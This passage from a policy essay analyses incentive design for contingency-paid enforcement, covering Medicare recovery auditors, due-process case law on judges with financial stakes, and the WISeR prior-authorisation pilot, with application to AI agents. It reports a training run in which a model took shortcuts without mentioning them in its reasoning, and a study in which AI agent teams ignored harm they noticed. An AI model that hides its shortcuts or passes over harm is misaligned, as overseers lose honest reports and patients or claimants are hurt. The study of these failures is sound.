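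In 2011 CMS let recovery auditors challenge whether a patient had needed a hospital stay. The amount they reclaimed from hospitals rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012. Appeals to administrative law judges, the third of Medicare's four levels of administrative appeal, rose from 41,733 in fiscal 2010 to 432,534 in fiscal 2014, according to GAO's *Medicare Appeals Process*. There were 77 judges in early 2016, so the fiscal 2014 filings came to more than 5,600 per judge. These figures cover all Medicare appeals at that level, but the health department attributed the growth partly to recovery auditors' denials and partly to a greater readiness to appeal, according to Mondaq's *GAO Highlights Significant Backlog in Medicare Appeals*.

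A backlog of appeals weakens a clawback because an auditor can use its fee for years before it might have to return it. The backlog also encourages settlements. In 2014 CMS paid hospitals that dropped their appeals 68 percent of the disputed money, without anyone deciding which of the auditors' findings had been right.

### How often the auditors were wrong

Published overturn rates differ so much that each side can cite one in its favor. The health department's inspector general found that providers appealed only 6 percent of overpayment findings from fiscal 2010 and 2011 and won 44 percent of those appeals, so about 2.6 percent of all findings were overturned, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OIG*. Hospitals point to surveys in which they reported appealing at least 40 percent of denials and winning 70 percent of those appeals, according to California Healthline's *OIG*. That would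 mean at least 28 percent of denials were overturned, more than ten times the inspector general's rate. Neither figure is conclusive, because the hospitals were reporting on themselves and the inspector general's period ended soon after the auditors began to challenge hospital stays.

Overturn rates also vary widely from year to year. Hospitals and other institutions won 83 percent of first-level appeals involving recovery auditors in 2009 but 11 percent in 2012, according to AAPC's *Appealing Pays, New OIG Report Determines*. The overturn rate for hospital claims was 22 percent in 2015 and 38 percent in 2016, according to HFMA's *RAC Recoveries Increase, as Problems Persist* (2018).

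These numbers don't give q, because q is a share of wrongful findings and nobody can count those from appeals alone. Random audits help estimate how many there are. Each month an independent contractor re-examines a random sample of claims on which the auditors found an improper payment. For 2012 it scored them at 92 percent accuracy or higher, according to HealthExec's *RAC report to Congress disputes accusations of poor accuracy*. If 8 percent of findings were wrong and appeals overturned 2.6 percent, q was about a third. This estimate is rough because it combines different years and treats every reversal as a real error. Most of the money came from hospitals and health systems, which have billing departments and lawyers, so q would probably be lower for a person contesting an $800 demand alone.

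RevCycleIntelligence reported that the accuracy scores for 2015 were 95 percent or higher. Those scores can be right even if hospitals won 38 percent of appeals the next year, because hospitals choose which findings to appeal and presumably pick the doubtful ones. The first two levels of appeal also accept new evidence, and from the second level upwards reviewers may decline to follow some of CMS's guidance, so an auditor can apply the guidance correctly to the file it has and still lose. An overseer who wants to know the error rate should rely on the random sample, provided that the people checking it are independent. Here CMS hires them and also has an interest in defending the programme.

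### Contract terms after the backlog

CMS then tightened the terms. From May 2015, it required auditors to be at least 95 percent accurate and to lose fewer than 10 percent of first-level appeals, according to CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017). The appeals limit excludes claims that the auditor denied for missing documents and claims that the provider corrected during the appeal. An auditor that falls short on accuracy is allowed to request fewer medical records, so it can bring fewer cases. CMS also began to base each provider's limit on record requests on its history of denied claims, so hospitals with few denials face fewer requests.

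Since October 2016, auditors have received no fee until the second level of appeal is over, so CMS doesn't have to recover the money from a firm that has already spent it. The rule still helps auditors when providers don't appeal, because the fee also becomes payable once the deadline to appeal has passed.

The current contract, CMS's *Statement of Work (SOW)* (2025), adds bonuses. The fee rises by 0.2 percentage points for each percentage point of accuracy above 95%, as measured by the monthly random audits. It also rises by 0.1 percentage points for each percentage point above 90% in the share of first-level appeals that uphold the auditor's findings.

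The accuracy bonus, though small, can be enough to make dropping wrong findings profitable. Suppose an auditor on a 15 percent fee has 100 findings of $10,000 each, five of them wrong, and nobody appeals. It earns $150,000. If it drops the five wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 100 percent and its fee to 16 percent, so it earns $152,000 from the remaining 95. Like the charge for estimated wrongful demands described above, the bonus penalises errors that no target has contested.

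The bonus scheme has two gaps, though. An auditor with ten wrong findings out of 100 would lose $7,500 in fees by dropping five of them and still earn no bonus, because its accuracy would be just under 95 percent. Below that threshold, the only deterrent is the threat of fewer record requests, a corrective plan or termination. The bonus also depends on the number of wrong findings, not their size. In the same example, a single wrong finding of $50,000 would earn a $7,500 fee and cost roughly $2,000 in lost bonus. A designer could close both gaps by starting the adjustment at zero errors and weighting each error by the money at stake.

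Other terms address problems that the fee creates. An auditor earns up to 1.5 percentage points more for reviewing recent claims, which counters the incentive to delay reviews. It must contact a provider at least once more before denying a claim for missing documents. It may decide a claim automatically only when the error is certain and, in coverage and coding cases, normally only when a written policy supports the decision. It needs CMS's approval to use AI. Michigan's MiDAS, which treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud, would have violated several of these requirements.

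It's hard to tell how well the reforms worked. The programme shrank at the same time, from billions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions, so the auditors may have become more accurate simply by keeping their easiest cases. Also, some of the appeals hospitals won in 2016 may have concerned findings from before the reforms.

### What the audits achieved

A strong study supports the case for such audits. Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, measured how hospitals responded when CMS let the auditors challenge hospital stays in 2011. Four firms each covered a separate region, and some were much more aggressive than others. Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a regional border. One hospital in Oklahoma, for example, had an audit rate of 1.44 percent, while its neighbours in Kansas averaged 5.42 percent.

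Auditors look for hospitals that make errors, so a high audit rate might mean that a hospital is badly run. To avoid this problem, Shi predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in the same state, which shows how aggressive the auditor is. The neighbouring hospitals had followed similar trends before 2011.

Hospitals that had one percentage point more of their admissions audited in 2011 had about 2 percent fewer admissions by 2012. Short stays, which Medicare suspected of being unnecessary, fell by 4.6 percent. Shi estimates that each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. In the $24 estimate, about 89 percent of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made and 11 percent from money that the auditors took back. If the results are extended to all hospitals, which requires strong assumptions, Medicare saved about $9 billion from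 2011 to 2015.

Hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on compliance for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this spending came in a single burst in 2011, and some of it went to software that checks whether a patient meets the rules for admission. Admissions stayed low even after CMS scaled the audits back.

Fewer admissions could have harmed patients, and Shi tested for this using a 2013 rule. The rule barred auditors from questioning the need for a stay that spanned two midnights, counting from the patient's arrival. Patients who reached the emergency department just after midnight were less likely to stay that long than those who arrived just before, so hospitals were more likely to face an audit for admitting them. Florida hospitals began admitting fewer of the patients who arrived after midnight. The reduction reached 25 percent among moderately sick patients, but these patients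 were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. The Florida records don't show deaths, and a return visit is an imperfect measure of harm.

A contingency fee with a clawback can produce large public savings. However, the study does not count wrongful findings, and its good results depended partly on who was audited. A hospital that fears an audit can buy software and make better decisions, whereas a benefits claimant may stop claiming. The fee was also only loosely tied to the benefit, because auditors earned a percentage of the money they recovered and nothing for the much larger savings from deterrence.

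Shi suggests that Medicare could audit intensively at first and less later, since hospitals keep the software they have bought. This would be risky with an AI agent's operator, who can lower a threshold the day after the audits stop.

### Timid enforcers and hidden errors

Penalties can also discourage correct demands, because appeals sometimes overturn those too. A target may find a missing payslip only after the demand arrives, or a reviewer may make a mistake. With a $1,420 penalty, if 5 percent of correct demands are overturned, the operator's average gain from a correct demand falls from $158 to $79. At 10 percent it falls to zero, and the operator has no reason to pursue anyone. CMS reduces this problem by excluding corrected claims from its 10 percent limit. An agency can also sample files the agent closed to see whether missed violations rise after a penalty takes effect.

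An operator can respond to a penalty by hiding its errors instead of making fewer. Under the $1,420 penalty, losing an appeal costs the operator $1,580, including the returned fee. If it instead paid the target $800 from its own funds to withdraw the appeal, it would save $780. The target would get its money back, but the agency would never learn that the demand was wrong. The agency should therefore treat appeals that end in a payment or a withdrawal as possible reversals and audit them.

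It can also let an operator that reports its own mistake return the fee without paying the penalty. But if the penalty is exactly $1,420, an operator that discovers a wrongful demand is still $2 better off on average if it doesn't report it, because it has already paid to send the demand. The penalty has to be above $1,440 for the operator to be better off reporting the mistake.

A penalty in training can conceal errors in a similar way. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

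The result comes from one accidental run that did not involve enforcement, but a fine for each reversal could tempt an operator to repeat it. If an agent notes that an employer's wage figure "may be an average", the note could help the target win an appeal, so the operator has a reason to train the agent not to write such notes. The agency can forbid this training in the contract and base penalties only on what independent auditors find. It can also check what share of the errors found by auditors were flagged in the agent's notes. If the error rate stays at 5 percent while the flagged share falls from a half to a tenth, the demands are no more accurate and the notes have become less useful for catching errors.

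## Separating the agent from the decision and the money

Clawbacks and penalties are meant to make wrongful demands expensive for the operator, but they still let it decide which demands to send. An agency can also divide the work so that whoever finds a suspected violation does not decide the case, and whoever decides it does not benefit from the proceeds. The running example has neither separation. The operator's agent finds an apparent overpayment, concludes that the target owes the money, and sends a demand that earns the operator $160.

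American courts have spent a century working out how large a financial interest an enforcer may have. The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law", which includes the right to an impartial decision-maker.

### Judges with a stake in the fines

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, ran what locals called "the Liquor Court". He sat without a jury and tried people from anywhere in a county of more than half a million. He collected costs only when he convicted. They were $12 in Tumey's case and earned him $696.35 in under eight months, on top of his salary. Detectives received 15 percent of each fine and the prosecutor 10 percent. When a majority of village voters signed a petition against the scheme, the mayor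 replied that he would keep the court going if the village needed the money.

The Court reversed Tumey's conviction for possessing alcohol. It held that a procedure violates due process if it might tempt "the average man as a judge" to convict without enough proof. Tumey did not have to show that the mayor was biased. The Court also objected that the mayor was responsible for the village's finances, which the fines supported.

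That second objection decided *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972). The mayor of Monroeville, also in Ohio, kept none of the traffic fines he imposed, but his court supplied between 37 and 51 percent of the village's revenue from 1964 to 1968. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this created enough temptation to disqualify him as a judge. Ohio argued that a convicted driver could get a completely new trial in another court. The majority answered that a defendant is entitled to a neutral judge the first time, and that nothing suggested the chance of reversal would weaken the incentive to convict. Two justices dissented because they would not assume that mayors would break their oaths.

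In New Orleans, the benefit went to the judges' offices. Whenever a defendant bought a commercial bail bond, 1.8 percent of its value went into a fund that paid for clerks, court reporters and office supplies. This money covered 20 to 25 percent of the fund's spending. In *Caliste v. Cantrell* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that a magistrate who set bail and also helped manage the fund had an unconstitutional conflict of interest. One of the men who sued had spent more than a month in jail because he could not afford a bond.

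In *Cain v. White* (2019), the Fifth Circuit reached the same result for fines and fees, which supplied about a quarter of the fund. The judges who controlled the fund also decided whether people could pay. When collections fell, their court cut services and staff pay, and the judges tried to collect more.

*Caliste* also describes an older Mississippi case in which justices of the peace earned more when more cases came to their courts, so they had a reason to please the police officers and creditors who brought the cases. A firm that an agency hires to review an AI agent's demands would have a similar incentive if it were paid per case and hoped for repeat business.

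The rule may be harder to apply when the money goes to a private company. A later Fifth Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of a bias claim involving a company's campaign contributions. The Institute for Justice asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had considered only the contributions and ignored how the system operated.

### Officials and lawyers who bring the case

Courts allow more financial interest in someone who accuses than in someone who judges. In *Marshall v. Jerrico* (1980), a Labor Department official fined a restaurant company $103,000 for more than 150 violations of child labour law. The penalties went to the official's agency to cover its enforcement costs. The company objected to the fine, and an administrative law judge removed the $84,500 that the official had added for wilfulness.

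The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrangement unanimously. The official resembled a prosecutor, because an employer who objected got a new hearing at which the official had to prove the case. His salary was fixed, and penalties came to less than 1 percent of the agency's budget. The national office controlled the money, so he could not be sure that his own office would receive any of it. The Court did not say how large a prosecutor's interest could be, or whether a stricter rule might apply if money led an official to pursue particular people rather than enforce more zealously in general.

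In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), the Supreme Court of California considered a much larger financial stake. Cities and counties had hired private law firms to sue manufacturers of lead paint. The firms would receive 17 percent of the net recovery if they won and nothing if they lost. In 1985, the same court had disqualified a lawyer hired by the city of Corona to close down an adult bookshop. The city paid him $60 an hour, which would fall to $30 if he lost. The court reasoned that some civil cases require the government's lawyer to be absolutely neutral.

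In 2010 the court narrowed that rule. Taft's *Can Public Entities Hire Contingency Fee-Paid Attorneys to Prosecute Public Nuisance Cases?* explains that the court allowed contingency fees in cases like the lead paint suit, where the defendants faced no criminal punishment and public lawyers kept control. The contracts had to give government lawyers a veto and the sole power to settle, and a senior government lawyer had to supervise the case personally. Defendants also had to be free to contact the government's lawyers directly. But written terms and practice can differ. Two of the original contracts gave the private firms "absolute discretion" over whom to sue, while the declarations filed in court described complete public control.

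In *Privatizing Public Litigation*, Lemos (2016) found that courts had mostly rejected constitutional challenges to such fees, although challenges to private involvement in criminal prosecutions had some success. She argues that governments can outsource a task most safely when they can specify it in advance and check the result. By that test, a contractor's agent is better suited to matching wage records than to deciding whether a claimant lied.

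### How the cases might apply to an AI agent

None of these cases involved AI, so applying them to an agent is inference.

| Case | Closest arrangement with an AI agent | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *Tumey* | The operator's agent decides cases, and the operator keeps 20 percent of each demand | Unconstitutional if the demand counts as a judgment |
| *Ward* | A public agency's own agent decides, under an official who relies on the money to balance the budget | Unconstitutional on the same condition |
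| *Caliste* and *Cain* | The proceeds pay for the deciding office's staff and software | Probably unconstitutional if that office also controls the money |
| *Marshall* | The agent proposes a demand, salaried officials issue it, and a separate judge hears objections | Probably lawful |
| *Santa Clara* | A contractor's agent prepares civil cases for a percentage, and public officials decide them | Probably lawful in California if the officials have real control |

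A court would probably focus on the people who set the agent's thresholds and keep the $160, though an operator might argue that software isn't tempted because it doesn't gain personally. The *Tumey* test concerns the arrangement, which might therefore fail even if the agent has a good record in safety tests.

The outcome would depend largely on whether the court saw the agent's demand as a judgment or an accusation. An agency would cite *Marshall* to argue that it was an accusation, since the fine there also became final if the employer failed to object within 15 days. But penalties in *Marshall* were a tiny part of the agency's budget, while an operator on a percentage contract may have no other income. If the operator's agent also tended to target people who were unlikely to appeal, the court would have to address a question *Marshall* left open, whether a financial interest may influence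 enforcement against particular people.

Combining investigation and decision is harder to challenge when no money is involved. *Cain* describes a 1955 case, *In re Murchison*, in which a judge questioned witnesses as a one-man grand jury and then convicted two of them of contempt. The Supreme Court found a violation of due process. But twenty years later, in *Withrow v. Larkin*, it let a medical licensing board both investigate a doctor and decide the case. A salaried agency could therefore probably use one agent for both jobs, although a model that misread a wage record while investigating may well misread it again when deciding.

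*Santa Clara* fits poorly for a different reason. A government lawyer can follow one lawsuit for years, but an official who has to approve 500 demands in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, so it would be difficult to say the official controls them.

These cases may not apply to private enforcement, since the due process clauses restrict governments. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) describes how American regulators require large companies to police other businesses. Banks must monitor debt collectors, for example, and Facebook must monitor app developers. The company's main sanction is to stop doing business with the violator, which can be devastating. Van Loo finds that this enforcement lacks transparency and that courts are unlikely to overturn it. If such a company used an AI agent to cut off suppliers, any separation of powers would probably have to come from a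 statute or a contract.

### Rules on automated decisions

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. The agent in the running example fits this description. A similar agent at a tax office might fall outside the list, because the Act's recitals exclude administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the law enforcement category.

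These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and the date for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The dates moved partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight stayed the same. Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

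Under the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override or stop it, and must know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Deployers must give them training, authority and support. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. None of these duties limits how the agency pays its operator, so an operator paid a 20 percent share could comply with all of them.

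Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and national or EU laws with suitable safeguards, and a benefits agency would normally need such a law. Under regulators' guidance, token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An agent's recommendation could also count as an automated decision, even if an official signs the letter. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so an agency that relies on an exception should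 check the text in force.

In the United States, federal policy comes mainly from memoranda by the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, replaced the 2024 policy and calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to introduce testing, impact assessments, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, and required them to stop using systems without these safeguards unless they obtained a waiver. The memorandum does not bind state benefits offices.

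In the 2024 report to the Administrative Conference, Karanicolas doubts that rules of this kind are enough. He points out that risk assessments deal better with structural harms than with harm to individuals, and that existing frameworks use words such as "fair" and "explainable" without a proper working definition. He also wants agencies to plan ahead for retiring systems that fail. If an agency has a percentage contract, its plan would have to cover the operator's lost income, because otherwise the operator would have a financial reason to defend a failing agent.

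### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Both the EU and US rules rely on human oversight, which Karanicolas calls unsatisfactory because review "is not always meaningful". The legal and technology scholar Ben Green made the fullest case against it in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people generally can't do what the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to tell the two apart. He says the policies also do harm by making a flawed system look safe and by shifting blame to the reviewer. Before an agency deploys an algorithm, Green would require it to show that its form of oversight works in practice.

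Records from working systems raise the concern that human review can be a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims that a program had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In Poland, job centre staff could override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories of support, but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. A low override rate is ambiguous, because reviewers should rarely override a program that is nearly always right. A review lasting 1.2 seconds is much stronger evidence of inadequate checking, since nobody can read a medical file in that time. Michigan's fraud findings were often wrong even when an investigator had handled them.

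An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by mixing files that an independent investigator has already found to be wrongful into the normal queue, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Suppose reviewers stop 30 of 100 such files. If the agent proposes 1,000 demands and 460 are wrongful, as in the earlier example, about 322 wrongful demands will still go out. The agency can also hide the agent's recommendation from half the reviewers. If reviewers stop 60 of the same 100 files without the recommendation and 30 with it, seeing the recommendation has halved the number of wrongful files they catch.

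Such tests can show whether a reviewer has enough time. The reviewer also needs authority, because one who must write a page to reject a demand but can approve it with a click will learn to approve. The agency should therefore require as much explanation for an approval as for a rejection. It should also employ the reviewers itself and pay them the same whatever they decide. If the operator employs them, it can overload them with cases or quietly replace those who reject too many demands. These conditions follow from what is known about incentives and deference, but an agency still has to find out whether they are enough in its own office.

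### Using one AI to check another

A second AI could read every file in full, which no affordable team of people could do. Whether it would catch the first agent's errors depends partly on how similar the two are. If the first agent is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the checker misses a fifth of those errors at random, only 2 percent of cases end in an undetected error. But if both are copies of the same model, and 80 percent of the errors come from a misreading they share, the checker misses all of those and a fifth of the rest. Undetected errors then occur in 8.4 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent with no checker.

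A team of agents can also perform worse than one agent working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers on the same tasks, with the same Claude model in both. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could both catch nearly every case and stay within the cost target. Programs written by teams caught fewer cases than those written by single agents, by 36 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. But in a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

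The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work and tested the whole program less often. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing harm and fixing it statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system. This brought most teams close to the level of a single agent. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation also helped.

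These results show that separating investigation from decision protects the target from an investigator biased towards winning, but also creates a handover at which each agent may act as if the other had checked the payslips. An agency that uses AI for both stages should therefore make the deciding agent responsible for checking whether the debt is real, give it direct access to the employer's records, and let it stop any demand. The agency should also use a different model for each stage where it can.

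Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and none of the tasks involved enforcement or a share of the proceeds. Their remedy is meant only to make a team behave as a single agent would, so if a recovery target would lead a single agent to send wrongful demands, a well-organised team may send them too.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

An independent decision before the demand goes out protects people who would never appeal. Of the 460 wrongful demands in the example, appeals overturn only 46 when q is 0.1. A decision-maker who catches 80 percent of errors would stop 368 of the 460, whether or not the targets can read the letter or afford a lawyer. This is a practical argument for the rule in *Ward* that a later appeal does not make up for a biased first decision.

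Targets still need notice, because they often have evidence that the agency lacks. A useful notice gives the weeks in question, the wage figure and its source, and the agency's calculation of the debt. It names an official who can change the result, and it goes to an address the person still uses, in a language they can read. The agent can produce all this at almost no cost, so expense no longer justifies a vague letter. If the person doesn't reply, the decision-maker should still rule on the evidence, because treating silence as proof was one of the central faults of Michigan's MiDAS.

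The reasons also need checking, because a language model can write a convincing explanation for a wrong decision. Each statement in the notice should point to a record that the target can see. For example, the notice should say "Your employer reported $500 for the week of 3 March", which a person can dispute with a payslip, rather than "Our analysis identified an inconsistency".

The appeal should be a fresh hearing before someone whose budget does not depend on the result, and the agency should have to prove the debt. The appeal should also suspend collection. Otherwise a person who needs the money for rent may settle even a strong case.

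### Sending the money elsewhere

After finding the New Orleans arrangement unconstitutional, the Fifth Circuit suggested that the only remedy might be to cut the direct link between the money the local court raised and the fund that supported it. The usual way to do this is to send the proceeds to a general fund, from which the legislature pays for public services. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by a mayor who received a fixed salary from such a fund and had only one of five votes on the city's finances.

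A general fund does not help if it is small and the decision-maker has to keep it funded, as in Monroeville. The fund should be large enough that no single office's contribution is noticeable. The same rule should cover every kind of proceeds. Monroeville's police chief testified that when he had the choice, he regularly charged people under village ordinances instead of state law. Fines under the ordinances went to the village, while fines in state cases went to the county. A benefits agency that sent repayments to the treasury but kept the penalties would give its staff a similar reason to call mistakes fraud.

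Ministers can restore the pressure by writing expected recoveries into a budget, as Australia's government did with Robodebt. A finance ministry can still forecast recoveries, but it should not cut the agency's funding when they fall short.

Independent decisions alone do not make weak cases unprofitable, so the operator's share needs separate treatment. If the decision-maker stops 80 percent of wrongful demands and q is 0.1 for the rest, a file that the operator knows to be wrong still earns the operator 0.2 × 0.9 × $160 − $2, or $26.80 on average. The operator would therefore profit from submitting every weak file it had, and so many files would leave the decision-maker less time for each.

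A flat fee for a fixed list of files removes that incentive. If a statute requires a percentage, the agency can charge the operator about $27 for each file it submits, whatever the outcome. With the $27 charge, a correct $800 demand would still earn the operator $131, but the operator would lose money on genuine overpayments below about $145. Without the independent decision, the charge would have to be $142 to have the same effect.

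## Judging two schemes in operation: Medicare reviews and immigration tracing

The Medicare pilot WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pays private companies a percentage of the money they save by refusing treatment requests. CMS's notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), set the pilot to run for six years from 1 January 2026. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company reviewing requests in each state. The payment rules are public, so anyone can apply the earlier checks to them.

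In the terms used so far, the company is the operator and refusing to approve treatment is the enforcement action. A refusal is wrongful if the treatment meets Medicare's coverage rules. Approving treatment that breaks those rules is a missed violation.

CMS has reasons to worry about missed violations. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which gives them a financial reason to provide more. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on services of little value in 2022. After Medicare began requiring prior approval for a few outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and vein treatment, its half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. An evaluation of prior approval for routine ambulance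 journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths.

This is useful evidence for prior approval, but not for paying reviewers per refusal, because Medicare normally pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide.

### From request to appeal

A doctor who wants to provide one of the 13 listed services, such as a steroid injection in the spine for back pain, can first ask the company for approval, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company compares the patient's records with Medicare's coverage rules and should usually answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.

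A clinician has to review the request before the company refuses it. Virtix Health, which handles requests in Washington, explains in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that the software can approve a request but cannot refuse one. EviCore's "dial" works the same way. In both cases, the threshold for automatic approval determines how many requests reach someone who can refuse them.

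After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and can ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty, but can't appeal the refusal itself. To reach Medicare's appeals system, the doctor has to provide the treatment anyway, submit a claim that the regional contractor will deny, and appeal that denial. This is a big risk when the treatment is expensive. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no claim and therefore no appeal.

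The doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient first. The regional contractor then holds the claim while the company asks for the medical records. If the records don't arrive within 45 days, the contractor denies the claim. The doctor can appeal that denial at once, and has a reason to because the bill is unpaid.

### What a refusal earns

For each refusal that qualifies, CMS pays the company:

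regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when it covered the service. It includes most other items billed for the same visit but excludes the patient's share. The discount is the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. This discount stops the company from being paid for savings that Medicare was already making. The multiplier depends on a quality score for the company's accuracy, speed and other performance.

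With a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 5 percent, the payments are:

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100 percent | 100 percent | $237.50 |
| 60–84 percent | 95 percent | $225.63 |
| Below 60 percent | 90 percent | $213.75 |

The worst possible score therefore costs the company $23.75 per refusal. A company with 1,000 paid refusals would lose $23,750 by falling from the top band to the bottom one, and could make up the loss with 111 more refusals. The bands also make the incentive uneven, because a company gains nothing by raising its score from 85 to 100 percent or by preventing a fall from 59 to 20.

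An approval earns nothing. Whether a wrongful refusal is profitable depends on how often the doctor gets it corrected and on how much the company spends on the case. Suppose an automatic approval costs almost nothing, a clinician's time to confirm a refusal costs $50, and a resubmission costs another $50. These costs are invented. If q is the chance that a resubmission or appeal corrects a wrongful refusal, the company's average gain from one is

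$237.50(1 − q) − $50 − $50q

which is positive if q is below about 65 percent. At the lowest quality score, the figure is 62 percent. Falling from the top quality band to the bottom one therefore hardly changes which wrongful refusals are worth making.

The price of the treatment matters much more. With a $10,000 benchmark and the same discount, the company earns $2,375 per refusal at the top quality score, while the clinician's time still costs $50. The company would then lose money on wrongful refusals only if doctors got more than about 96 percent of them corrected. CMS could reduce this difference by paying the same amount per review for cheap and expensive treatments.

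### Weighing the safeguards

The clinician's review helps because it may catch mistakes and makes refusals more expensive. In the example, if confirming a refusal cost nothing, wrongful refusals would be profitable up to a q of 83 percent instead of 65 percent. But the reviewing clinicians work for the companies, according to a CMS fact sheet, so they are not independent of the companies' financial interests. The limits of human review described earlier also apply.

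CMS does not pay for a refusal if the company approves a resubmission within 120 days or the doctor wins an appeal. If the appeal succeeds after CMS has paid, CMS takes the money back. The company loses its fee but pays no further penalty, which is the weakness the penalty formula was meant to correct. CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter before settling payments, which gives doctors time to resubmit, but it may pay half of the expected total in advance.

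CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says a company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits. CMS argues that this encourages a correct decision the first time, because the company pays for every further review. That is true if the doctor resubmits, but if the doctor gives up, the company keeps the payment and avoids the cost of another review.

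The 120-day limit also leaves a gap. Suppose a company refuses a treatment in January and approves a fresh request from the same doctor in June. Under the participant guide, the June request counts as new, and nothing in the payment conditions cancels the payment for January's refusal. If the company instead refused the June request, it could earn a second payment. CMS could close the gap by cancelling the first payment whenever Medicare later approves the same treatment for the same condition.

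Missing paperwork creates a more serious problem. The guide lets a company refuse a request for technical errors, too little documentation, or failure to meet the medical criteria. Virtix says its refusals most often happen because documents do not yet fully meet the coverage criteria. If a doctor never sends the missing document, the company may earn the full payment without anyone establishing whether the patient needed the treatment. Paying less, or nothing, for refusals based on incomplete records would remove the incentive to issue them.

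CMS also promises regular audits of whether decisions follow its coverage rules. These could catch errors that no doctor contests, so they may be the most important safeguard. But the results affect payment mainly through the small quality multiplier. The score also adds up points from several measures, so a company might make up for some wrong decisions with fast ones. A charge for each estimated wrongful refusal, like the earlier one for wrongful demands, would make accuracy matter much more.

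A doctor qualifies for an exemption by making at least 10 requests in an assessment period and having at least 90 percent of them approved. The first exemptions took effect in July 2026 and last at least a year. The company has a conflict of interest because its refusals determine who qualifies. A doctor with 100 requests and 15 refusals stays in the programme, and those refusals could earn the company $3,562.50 at the benchmark used above.

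Companies may lower the threshold but not raise it. Virtix lowered it to 80 percent, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). At that threshold, the doctor in the example would be exempt, and Virtix would give up the income from those refusals. This is some evidence that the company does not try to maximise refusals at every opportunity, although the exemption also saves it the cost of reviewing 100 requests.

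Finally, CMS can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot. Removal would cost the company several years' income, which is a far greater threat than a 10 percent reduction. How this threat affects accuracy depends on whether CMS finds wrongful refusals and is willing to act on them.

### The first months

CMS had to use some of these powers almost immediately. It wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026, and Hanson describes the letters and replies:

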